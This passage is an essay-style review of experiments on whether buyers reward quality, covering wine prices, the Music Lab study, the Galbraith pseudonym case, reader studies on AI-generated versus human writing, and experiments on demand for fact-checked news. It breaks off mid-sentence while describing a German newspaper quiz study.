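### When tasters see a price

Shoppers do see prices, and the price can change how a wine seems to taste. In 2008 Hilke Plassmann, Antonio Rangel and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people as they tasted what they were told were five wines, priced from $5 to $90. There were only three wines, two of which were served twice at different prices. One of those two was a $90 wine, presented once at its true price and once as a $10 wine. According to Caltech, where Rangel worked, people liked it much better at $90, and a brain region associated with pleasure was more active. When the same people tasted the wines without seeing prices, their ratings were unrelated to what the wines cost.

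Rangel said the hard finding from the scans was the brain activity. He found it difficult to believe that the tasters' experience hadn't changed, but he had no firm evidence that it had. In an experiment that supports his belief, Lee, Frederick and Ariely added vinegar to beer and told some drinkers before they tasted it and others afterwards. Those told beforehand liked it less, which suggests that the information changed the taste itself and not just the rating people thought they should give.

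Later studies mostly agree that price can change ratings, but they disagree about how:

- Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, a team that included Plassmann, gave 30 people identical wines at different stated prices. The average rating was 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18. In a blind tasting a week later it was 5.03, so the low price had done nearly all the work. It made no difference whether people had to pay for the wine.
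- Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, reports a pilot experiment in which a $5 price tag lowered ratings more than a $50 tag raised them.
- Almenberg and Dreber (2011) found the reverse. Revealing a high price before the tasting raised ratings considerably, though only among women, and revealing a low one did no harm.
- In Basel, Werner and colleagues labelled some glasses with false prices. The 10-franc wine became more pleasant when the label said 40, but the 65-franc wine lost nothing when the label said 16. They made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so this result is tentative.

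None of these experiments used books, but if the effect carries over, enjoying an expensive hardback more than a cheap e-book would be weak evidence that the hardback was better written. The extra enjoyment might be real, but paying for it wouldn't reward quality, because the publisher of a bad book can charge a high price too.

### Music Lab

Buyers of books and music also see what other people are buying. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how this affects a song's success, using a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the site's 14,341 visitors came from a site for teenagers. A visitor could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it free.

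The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went into one of eight separate "worlds", where each title also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded it, starting from zero. Since the songs were the same and the visitors were alike, any difference between the worlds beyond ordinary sampling variation had to come from people following one another. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment and were ranked from most to least downloaded in the second.

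The counts did influence which songs visitors played. When the songs were in random order, a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. When the list ran from most to least popular, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

This made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. In the second experiment it was about 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. The songs were the same, so differences in quality, which explain such gaps in Rosen's superstar theory, could not have made inequality more than double. The size of a hit's lead is therefore a poor measure of how much better it is.

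To see how closely success followed merit, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in the worlds with its share in the independent group, which they called its "quality". Star ratings largely matched downloads, as songs with higher average ratings were much more likely to be downloaded by people who played them (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On average, better songs did better in the worlds. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. For example, one song came first in one world and 40th in another.

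A song's average success across all eight worlds was strongly related to its popularity in the independent group. But a real book is released only once, so its sales reflect a single outcome rather than an average.

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the second experiment with 2,930 visitors who were older and more international. Success was again more unequal and less predictable when people saw the counts. It seemed more predictable than among the teenagers, perhaps because the new visitors played twice as many songs, which gave good ones more chances to be heard. In the original experiments, the median visitor played one song and downloaded none.

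The two audiences also liked different songs. Songs' popularity in the two independent groups had a correlation of only 0.37. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the older visitors' two. Salganik and Watts therefore call their measure "appeal", which is a better word for it than "quality". Like sales, it is based on usage, but it is a cleaner measure because people chose without seeing what others had done.

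*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a follow-up experiment in which visitors saw false information about which songs were popular. The link between a song's appeal and its popularity weakened, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Misleading people about what is popular can therefore make them buy less, as well as choose worse products.

Real markets may reward quality more reliably than Music Lab did. The researchers excluded bands that were already well known, which probably narrowed the range of quality. A wider range might have included an outstanding song that won in every world. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better product could recover from a bad start. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose the product they think is best, it becomes more popular, which leads others to choose it, until it overtakes the early favourite. But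 Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and reviews add to it. The experiment also tested only whether better songs attract more listeners. Nobody paid for the songs, so it doesn't show whether buyers would pay more for quality.

### *The Cuckoo's Calling*

In April 2013 Little, Brown published *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by an unknown writer named Robert Galbraith. In July the *Sunday Times* revealed that Galbraith was J. K. Rowling, who wrote the Harry Potter books. The text stayed the same, so the case resembles a blind test in which buyers learned who the author was partway through.

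Accounts of the early sales range from under 500 copies to 8,500 because they include different kinds of sales. Cader (2013), in *Books In the News*, gives the British publisher's figures of 1,400 print copies and 800 e-books sold at home, 2,000 copies exported and 3,800 audio downloads, for a total of 8,000. Publishers Weekly's *Stat Shot, ‘The Cuckoo’s Calling’* (2013) adds 504 copies in the United States, which brings the total almost exactly to the 8,500 that Rowling reported.

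British readers bought 43 hardbacks in the week before the news and 17,662 in the week after it, about 400 times as many, according to Battersby (2013), in *JK Rowling's unmasking boosts sales of The Cuckoo's Calling*. Publishers Weekly reported that American sales reached only 3,630 in the first full week, because shops had run out, and about 66,000 in the next.

Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, saw the episode as a rerun of his experiment. In *J.K. Rowling*, published in Gulf News, he argued that Rowling had started again as an unknown and written a book that critics praised but almost nobody bought. He concluded that her earlier success probably owed more to luck than to unique talent. If Galbraith had been a real person, he thought, the book would almost certainly have stayed obscure.

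The Galbraith case proves that an able writer can publish a well-reviewed novel and sell few copies, and that a name can multiply sales without any change in the writing. One case can't show how often this happens, or what Galbraith would have sold after a paperback and a few sequels. Associated Press' *JK Rowling says 'The Cuckoo's Calling' had TV offers* (2013) reports that he already had two offers from television companies. Rogers, in *Robert Galbraith Didn’t Sell. Why is Anyone Surprised?*, adds that Galbraith couldn't go out and promote his book because he didn't exist.

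Hardly any readers had opened the book before Rowling was named as its author, so the case also doesn't show that they failed to recognise good writing. Those who bought it in July may have been curious about the news, or they may have enjoyed Harry Potter and trusted Rowling to write another good book, which would have been a sensible use of a brand name. Curiosity can't be the whole explanation, because the next Galbraith novel also sold well a year later, when her authorship was well known. Publishers Weekly reported that Americans bought about 21,000 copies in its first few days, even though Amazon had refused to take advance orders.

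The gain came mainly from selling more copies. The clearest sign of a higher price was on auction sites, where bidders offered thousands of dollars for signed first editions, but the quality of the writing hardly explains those bids.

### Do experienced readers resemble trained tasters?

The best reply to the wine experiments is that training changed the result. If experienced readers resemble trained tasters, they might still recognise good writing even if other readers don't.

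Experience is different from training, however. In Basel, 96% of the visitors said they drank wine regularly, yet they enjoyed the expensive wines no more than the cheaper ones. Someone who reads fifty thrillers a year may be more like these visitors than like a sommelier, who is closer to an editor or critic. Goldstein and colleagues also couldn't tell whether courses had taught people to like expensive wine or had attracted people who already did. Finding out would require assigning the training at random.

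A comparable test for books would give unmarked novels to critics and ordinary readers and see whose ratings matched the books' acclaim. Apparently nobody has run one. Blind comparisons of human and generated writing raise the same doubt about who is judging. The early reviews of *The Cuckoo's Calling* come fairly close to such a test, because the reviewers didn't know who had written it. *The Times* called it "scintillating", and Battersby quotes similar praise from *Publishers Weekly*. But an editor who had turned the manuscript down thought it was well written but "didn't stand out", and at least eight publishers had rejected the first Harry Potter book. Quandt (2007), whom Goldstein and colleagues cite, also found little agreement among wine experts' ratings.

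Readers may need less special training than tasters to recognise some kinds of quality. Most adults have read for years and can spot a muddled paragraph. Recognising literary merit probably takes more training, and judging a report's accuracy takes knowledge of its subject. Such knowledge doesn't always make people pay more. Pharmacists are more likely than other shoppers to buy the cheap version of a painkiller, because they know it contains the same drug.

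Experts could still help everyone else by telling them what is good, but that seems hard to do in words. In another of Weil's experiments, about half the tasters found the odd glass out. Of those, only about half correctly matched a critic's descriptions to the two wines, which is no better than chance.

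## Experiments on how readers judge and pay for AI-generated writing

Researchers have tested generated text in three ways. In a blind comparison, readers see a human text and a generated one without knowing which is which, so they can judge only the words. In a label experiment, everyone reads the same text, but some readers believe a person wrote it and others believe a language model did. In a payment experiment, researchers ask readers to give up money or time.

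Blind and labelled tests can give opposite results. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people rated AI-generated poems higher than human ones, but rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, as Abel and Johnson (2025) report in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. The models that wrote those poems are long out of date, but later experiments with prose have found both effects, though not among all readers.

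### Trained writers against language models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a blind comparison of literary prose by trained writers and language models. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and the same 20 samples of each author's work. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

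The MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one generated by AI. For each pair, they chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own excerpts.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the generated excerpt 58% of the time, the odds for it are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds for the human excerpt are 42 to 58, or 0.72. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio above 1 means readers preferred the generated text. Because odds ratios make a preference look larger than it is, the table also gives the share of choices that went to the generated excerpt. For the prompted models, these shares are calculated from the odds ratios.

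| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio (95% interval) | Chose AI | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio (95% interval) | Chose AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |

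With ordinary prompting, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts on quality nearly three times in four, while the general readers leaned towards the generated ones. Trained and untrained tasters disagreed about wine in a similar way. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the generated excerpts, although the trained readers' preference on quality was modest, and the lower end of the interval was 52%.

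General readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If vertical quality is what all informed buyers would agree on, the general readers either saw little of it in these excerpts or cared about different things. A publisher can't easily charge them all more for a refinement that only some of them like.

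The MFA writers seem to have disliked the habits of generated prose, such as its clichés. Among prompted excerpts, they less often chose texts that Pangram, a program that detects generated text, scored as more machine-like. Pangram flagged 97% of those excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the MFA writers' tendency to avoid machine-like texts largely disappeared after fine-tuning. General readers did not show this tendency with either kind of excerpt.

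The fine-tuned model had one advantage, because it had trained on an author's entire output while the human writers worked from 20 samples and a description. The human writers were also imitating somebody else's voice, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done in their own. A 450-word excerpt lets readers judge sentences and paragraphs, but gives them little basis for judging plot or whether they would still be interested 200 pages later. The study does undermine the belief that ordinary educated readers will reject machine prose on sight.

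A larger but less controlled test gave a similar result. In March 2026 Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson of the *New York Times* published a quiz asking which passages read better. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI-generated text. The passages were short, and longer ones would probably favour human writers, according to FlowingData (2026), a website about data and statistics.

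### Thirty pages instead of one

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested much longer passages. For 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese, they compared the published English translation with one by a system built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted each translation, then reviewed and revised it. Fifteen avid readers each took two books and read the first 8,000 words of each in one version and then the other, without knowing which was which. At least a day later, they compared the two versions side by side, about 300 words at a time.

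After reading straight through, readers wanted to continue with the human translation in 19 of 30 cases (63%), but with so few comparisons the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 80%. When they compared passages side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 passages (68%), a difference too large to put down to chance.

Readers gave more than half of the machine translations (54%) one of the top two scores for willingness to keep reading, compared with 66% of the human translations. The machine translations were more uneven, with good and poor passages in the same book. Readers praised the human translations as clear and engaging.

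This experiment is the best evidence that readers can still prefer human prose to a 2026 model's, but the preference was clearest when they compared paragraphs side by side, which hardly anyone does with a novel. Someone reading for pleasure would notice less of the difference and so might pay less for it. A human novelist also created the plot and characters in both versions, so the experiment didn't test how a wholly generated novel would compare.

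Every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including language models acting as judges, favoured the machine translations, although readers liked them less. A publisher who relied on those scores would have misjudged which version its readers preferred.

### Who can tell that a machine wrote it

Readers can prefer human writing for its quality without knowing who wrote it. But readers who want to pay extra because a person wrote something need to know that a person did, and they may not be able to tell from the text.

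Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-generated. Four of the nine seldom or never used language models for writing. These four identified 57% of the AI-generated articles but also labeled about half of the human-written ones as AI-generated, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

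The other five readers often used language models for writing or editing. They identified 93% of the generated articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for generated text. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. They recognised words that models use often, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The untrained readers took any fancy word as a sign of machine writing, and believed that machines make more grammatical mistakes than people, when they actually make fewer.

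The researchers found one outstanding detector and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, so the experiment shows what skilled readers can do, not how common they are. Their skill was also uneven. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles from a newer model, o1-pro, and none after the researchers had the model disguise its style. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, a study from the same year, found that expert annotators correctly judged 87.6% of roughly 9,000 examples.

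Avid readers don't seem to have this skill just from reading a lot. After reading about 30 pages of each version, Ferstler's avid readers picked out the machine translation in 17 of 30 cases, when guessing would give 15. Some took dashes as a sign of AI, or assumed that AI wouldn't swear. They also tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human. They may have enjoyed it more because of that belief, or they may have liked one version better and concluded that a person must have written it. Separating these explanations requires holding the text constant.

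### The same words under different names

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed a language model had written it or helped write it. The penalty averaged 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's business school, where Berg works. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

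The researchers looked for conditions that would shrink the penalty and found none that reliably did. They compared poetry with prose and the first person with the third. They asked some people to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality. Some participants first read an article about AI's emotional abilities, and others learned the model's name and gender. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next.

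The researchers also tested prize-winning short stories by human writers. Labeling a story as written by a person using AI lowered its ratings almost exactly as much as labeling it as written by AI alone. A writer who admits to using a model for part of the work may therefore be no better off than one who admits to using it for everything.

In most of the experiments, the supposed human author was a participant in an earlier study, so readers weren't comparing AI with a famous writer. The AI label reduced perceived authenticity, which accounted statistically for the lower ratings. The experiments ended in mid-2024, and Michigan Ross calls it an open question whether the penalty will last as AI-generated writing becomes more common.

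In a smaller experiment, *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, both by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 when there was no label. None of these differences was statistically reliable. However, the gap between the human and AI labels was about 4%, close to the penalty in the larger study, and an experiment of this size would usually miss an effect that small, so the two studies may not conflict. The low score for unlabelled stories is odd if readers assume a human author by default, but it may be chance.

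The labels did change how much work people thought went into the story. They typically guessed that it took the human author 148 minutes and the AI 6. People who thought more work went into the story enjoyed it more, even among those who saw the AI label. Imagined effort might increase enjoyment, or people who enjoy a story might assume that it took longer to write.

### What people say they would pay

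In *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books*, Manewitsch and Kalb showed 1,101 American book buyers a mock online bookshop page for a book in a genre each had chosen. Everyone who saw a given book saw the same cover and description, but the named author was either a person or an AI. On average, people said they would pay up to $19.76 when the named author was a person and $14.13 when it was an AI, or 28% less.

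Participants didn't pay for or read any of either book, so the price gap may be smaller in real purchases. People who saw the human book also expected it to be better, rating its likely quality 5.19 out of 7, against 4.03 for the AI book. When Manewitsch and Kalb accounted for expected quality, the price gap almost disappeared. Buyers may therefore have been discounting a book they expected to be bad, and a good sample chapter could make them willing to pay more. But perceived effort and a sense of closeness to the author explained the gap equally well, and a sample chapter can't provide those. Because these beliefs are correlated, we can't tell from the survey which one matters.

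The gap was much smaller, at $1.79, among the quarter of participants who felt most positive about AI. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, where the study was done, adds that people also preferred human books when they had to choose. It describes the bias as weaker for non-fiction, but in the conference paper the bias was much the same in every genre.

### What readers bid for the end of a story

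Abel and Johnson tested whether such preferences hold when money is at stake. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, representative of the population in age, race and gender. Participants read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed fiction writer, and then the beginning of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's style. Half the participants learned this, while the other half believed Brown had written it.

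The story stopped as the professor began to answer a student who had used AI for her assignment. Participants then bid for the ending using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, offering part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of copying work. They also scored the story on seven qualities, and the researchers combined the scores into one index. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

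| Outcome | Average with human label | Change with AI label | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bid, in cents | 17.98 | −0.23 | −2.8 to +2.3 |
| Work offered, in minutes | 2.34 | −0.04 | −0.29 to +0.21 |
| Time spent on the first part, in seconds | 162 | −4 | −17 to +9 |
| Quality index, in standard deviations | 0.14 | −0.28 | −0.43 to −0.13 |

The AI label clearly lowered people's opinion of the story. They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and less worthy of a top literary journal. But the label barely changed how much they bid, how much work they offered or how long they read.

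Afterwards, 36.6% said they would have paid more for a human story than for an AI one, and only 1.5% said the opposite. Abel and Johnson (2025) round the first figure up to almost 40% in *Would you read a story written by a machine?* Most of those who favoured human writing said it was more meaningful, and nearly two thirds mentioned writers' livelihoods. Yet within this group, people who saw the AI label bid about as much as people who saw the human label. Those who saw the AI label had rated the story half a standard deviation lower, so they had noticed the label and disliked the idea that AI wrote the story.

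### How large a premium could be hiding

The experiment found "no difference", but its interval doesn't rule out readers paying up to 2.8 cents more for a human story, which is 15% of the average bid. The same proportion of the price of a $12 novel would be about $1.85.

The lower ratings suggest a smaller effect than that. Bids were 4.8 cents higher for each standard deviation increase in the quality index. The AI label lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations, so if bids had followed this pattern, they would have dropped by about 1.3 cents. That is well within the interval, so the experiment can't show that readers ignored their low opinion of the story when they bid. The researchers would have needed nearly 5,000 participants to detect a drop that small reliably.

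The result is evidence against a large premium. If readers had discounted the AI story by 28%, as Manewitsch and Kalb's book buyers said they would, bids would have fallen by about 5 cents, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop that size.

A more serious problem is that people had already read most of the story when they bid. Abel and Johnson call the stopping point the midpoint, but their *Pre-analysis Plan* put it about two thirds of the way through, and readers spent 162 seconds on the story before the break and only 55 after it. By then, someone who wants to know what the professor decides may not care whether AI wrote the story. In a bookshop, a buyer who dislikes AI can reject the book before reading any of it. Abel and Johnson note that they also measured reading time from the first line, but participants were being paid to take part, so starting the story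 wasn't much of a choice.

One of the 16 disclosure experiments avoided this problem. In it, 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece of writing, and the AI label did not significantly change how many accepted. But the label also had no clear effect on ratings unless the researchers had described the model in human-like terms, so the experiment is weak evidence that people pay for what they claim to dislike.

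Other features of Abel and Johnson's design may have brought the bids closer together. Participants set their bids with a slider that began in the middle, which may have drawn both groups towards the same figure. Both groups had read about Brown, so some of his prestige may have carried over to the machine's imitation of him. Participants also bid in private, so they could not impress anyone by supporting human art, which removes the motive behind conspicuous consumption.

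The most important limitation is that Abel and Johnson's participants, though they made real payments, each saw only one story with one label, whereas shoppers compare. A reader who would bid 18 cents for either story might still choose the human one every time if both were offered together at the same price. The human writer would then gain sales, but no premium, until the seller of the generated story cut its price by enough to outweigh that preference. Manewitsch and Kalb did offer side-by-side choices, but these were hypothetical. An experiment that let readers choose between a human story and a generated one at real prices would settle much of this, but none seems to exist yet.

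### Bids for human and AI-designed games

The closest thing to such a market is a set of three studies of computer games, with 1,025 participants, in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Amateurs and creative professionals designed small games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds. A language model designed other games by giving the same agent a single set of ideas, with no chance to test or revise the result. Players tried a game and then bid up to $1 to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version it came from.

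In the first study, players bid an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateurs. In a later study with new players, the AI's games also beat those of professionals, but by a smaller margin. Players found the AI's games more fun, creative and polished. After trying the games, they bid more for those they rated highly, and most of the extra money went to the AI's games.

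Telling players who had designed a game made no detectable difference to their bids. They bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human ones when they didn't know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Without labels, players couldn't tell the two apart. They put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. In one version, the researchers told players that the human designer would receive whatever they bid. This tested whether players would pay more to support a human creator, a motive that Abel and Johnson's participants had mentioned but couldn't act on because their bids didn't benefit any writer. Bids for human games didn't rise in this version either.

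The weakness of this evidence for writing is that the "human" games were really collaborations with an AI. Raj and colleagues' participants penalised AI assistance about as much as AI authorship. If players felt the same way, they would have marked down both kinds of game about equally, and the labels would have appeared to have no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply best to mid-level creative jobs, and they are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as books. Someone who plays a falling-blocks game for a minute also has little chance to start caring about its maker, whereas a reader may follow a novelist for decades.

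### Labels that certify a human author

Some writers' groups hope that a label will let readers who value human work find it and pay for it. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions reports that the Authors Guild, an American organisation for writers, has introduced a "Human Authored" mark. Amazon requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Handmade goods are a precedent, since Abel and Johnson note that they can sell for more than machine-made ones that work just as well.

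Nobody appears to have tested whether the Guild's mark, or any like it, raises the price of a book. The label experiments suggest that such a mark could improve readers' opinion of a text, but the payment experiments give little reason to expect that readers would pay much more for it. Almost all of these experiments compared a human label with an AI one, whereas book buyers would mostly choose between certified books and books with no label. Todasco and Cesare's participants guessed that an unlabelled story had taken 75 minutes to write, about half their guess for a human author but 12 times their guess for an AI. If readers already assume that unmarked books are human-written, they learn little from certification. It would become more valuable if they began to suspect that any unmarked book might be AI-generated.

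A certificate that did earn a premium would also attract cheats, because the seller of a generated book loses almost nothing by making a false claim unless somebody catches it. Most readers can't spot generated prose, but skilled ones might, since Russell's five experts as a group never mistook a human article for a generated one. A certifying body could hire people like them to check samples. These checks would work best against careless use of ordinary models. Fine-tuned prose got past the automatic detectors, and no one has reported whether it would also get past the experts. Authors who use AI for only part of a book have good reason to hide it, because readers punish partial use about as harshly as full use.

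## Experiments on whether readers pay for accurate news

Readers agree on accuracy more than on any other kind of quality, but few can check it themselves. To be paid for accuracy, a newspaper therefore has to persuade readers that its reports are accurate, for example by hiring fact-checkers and telling them about it.

### A newsletter with and without fact-checking

In early 2021, Chopra, Haaland and Roth offered Biden voters a free weekly newsletter containing the three top stories about the president's economic relief plan from MSNBC, a liberal news channel (*Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, 2021). They recruited only Biden voters so that the channel's politics would suit everyone. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also read that the researchers would fact-check every story and flag any inaccuracies.

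Participants had reason to want fact-checking. Among those who weren't offered it, 59% expected at least one of the three stories to contain a factual error, and on average they expected errors in 30% of stories. The researchers found errors in only 2 of 21 stories, so these expectations were too pessimistic. Almost everyone had at least some trust in the researchers' ability to check the facts, and people offered fact-checking expected the newsletter to be 0.14 standard deviations more accurate.

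Fact-checking hardly affected how many people wanted the newsletter. Sign-ups rose by 1.4 percentage points, from 49.7% to about 51%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from −1.7 to +4.5 points, so a large average effect is unlikely. This result comes from about 4,100 people who passed an attention check, which 44% of all recruits failed. An earlier version of the paper, *The Demand for Fact-Checking* (2021), included those who failed and found a rise of only 0.3 points.

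The small average concealed opposite reactions:

| Readers | Source of the stories | Signed up without fact-checking | Change with fact-checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | MSNBC | 49.7% | +1.4 points |
| "Very liberal" | MSNBC | 59.7% | −6.2 points |
| Everyone else | MSNBC | 45.0% | +4.5 points |
| All | Fox News | 34.3% | +10.0 points |

Chopra and colleagues call the third group moderates, though most described themselves as liberal. The researchers hadn't planned this split when they registered the experiment, which is usually a reason for caution. But chance alone would produce a gap of almost 11 points between the two groups only about once in a thousand experiments.

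The drop among very liberal readers is hard to explain if they cared only about accuracy, because they could have ignored the flags. Chopra and colleagues explain it with a model in which accurate news helps a reader make good decisions, which is worth α to her, and she also enjoys reading that she was right, which is worth β.

Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the relief plan is good. She expects MSNBC to praise the plan whenever it is good, and half the time when it is bad. Fact-checking changes what she learns only when the plan is bad and MSNBC would have praised it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. In those cases she gains α and loses β, so fact-checking changes the newsletter's value to her by 0.1 × (α − β). If α is $5, this raises the value by 30 cents when β is $2 and lowers it by 30 cents when β is $8.

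When the source is hostile, a reader's wish for accurate news no longer conflicts with her wish for pleasant news. She expects the errors from Fox News, a conservative channel, to be false attacks on a plan she supports, so removing them makes the news both more accurate and more pleasant. This is consistent with the 10-point rise in sign-ups for the Fox newsletter, although only 558 people received that offer and the true effect could be from 2 to 18 points. These readers also expected errors in 72% of the Fox stories, while the researchers found them in 11%, so they may have greatly overestimated how much the checkers would have to correct.

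### Slant that suits the reader

An article without errors can still mislead by leaving something out. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested how readers respond to such omissions by the *Boston Herald*. Only 3% of participants had read the *Herald* in the past year, so most had no firm opinion of it.

The first experiment concerned a report by the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office, which estimated that a bill for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. The *Herald* had published one article with both figures and another with only the job losses, which suited Republican opponents of the bill. The researchers told all participants what the report contained, then described the balanced article to half of them and the one-sided article to the other half. They offered everyone a free weekly newsletter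 of *Herald* stories for a month.

A second experiment, with different participants, used the *Herald*'s coverage of a Republican healthcare plan. This time the one-sided article suited Democrats. It reported that the plan would leave over 20 million more people without insurance, but omitted that it would cut the federal deficit by more than $100 billion. About 5,000 Biden and Trump voters took part in the two experiments. The table shows how much the one-sided article changed sign-ups, with 95% intervals.

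| Voters | Slant against their side | Slant towards their side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden voters | −8.6 points (−11.9 to −5.3) | −2.6 points (−6.4 to +1.2) |
| Trump voters | −5.2 points (−10.0 to −0.4) | +0.5 points (−3.6 to +4.5) |

These changes are large, because fewer than a fifth of people signed up even after reading about balanced coverage. Unfriendly slant reduced sign-ups by almost half among Biden voters and by more than a quarter among Trump voters.

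Readers also noticed slant that favoured their own side. Biden voters who learned that the *Herald* had left out the deficit figure rated the newsletter 0.54 standard deviations less accurate than those who learned of the balanced article. Yet their sign-ups fell by no more than chance could explain. Many apparently didn't mind lower quality when the slant favoured their side.

Friendly slant didn't attract readers either, as it should have if they only wanted their beliefs confirmed. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and confirmation matter about equally. The two kinds of slant concerned different bills, so the subject may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because for that the minimum wage would have to matter more to Biden voters and healthcare more to Trump voters.

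If these results hold for paid news, a newspaper whose readers all share its politics would gain little by being more balanced. A newspaper with readers on both sides could lose more from slant, since any omission would offend some of them.

### From sign-ups to money

Both newsletters were free, so the experiments measured interest rather than payment. In a separate test, Chopra and colleagues asked 298 people whether they wanted a newsletter of *New York Times* stories and had them bid for a 12-month subscription to the paper under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Those who wanted the newsletter bid 26% more on average.

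Sign-ups are therefore a reasonable sign of who values a newspaper. But making a newspaper more accurate might not raise bids, or might raise them only slightly. If fact-checking persuaded another 4.5% of readers to sign up, as it did among the moderates, and they bid as much as others who sign up, the average bid would rise by only about 1%. Even the 10-point gain for the Fox newsletter would correspond to a rise of less than 3%.

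Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, studied a related expense, paying for real photographs. They showed 2,870 British adults the same article from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, with either the original agency photograph of a protest or an AI-generated imitation. Each picture appeared with or without a line giving its source. Participants could then sign up for the site's newsletter.

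Of the readers shown the real photograph without a credit line, 36.5% signed up. In the other three groups, between 37.0% and 39.3% did, so using a real photograph brought no detectable gain. Readers couldn't tell the photograph the site had paid for from the unlabelled imitation. About the same share thought each was AI-generated, 47% in the case of the uncredited photograph. Adding the photographer's credit lowered that share only to 43%.

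People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people who already distrusted the site may have been more likely to think the picture was fake. If the belief itself reduced sign-ups, an honest publisher could pay for real photographs and still lose readers who thought they were fake.

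### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, studied the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024 and broke the Panama Papers story about offshore finance. Their experiment was based on the idea that AI fakes would make trustworthy news scarce and so more valuable. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, Filipe Campante wondered whether people who saw how hard it is to spot fakes would pay more for news they trust.

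Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited readers to take a quiz, by email for subscribers and through a pop-up window for a small share of website visitors. In total 17,199 people took it, of whom 16,195 were subscribers. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups:

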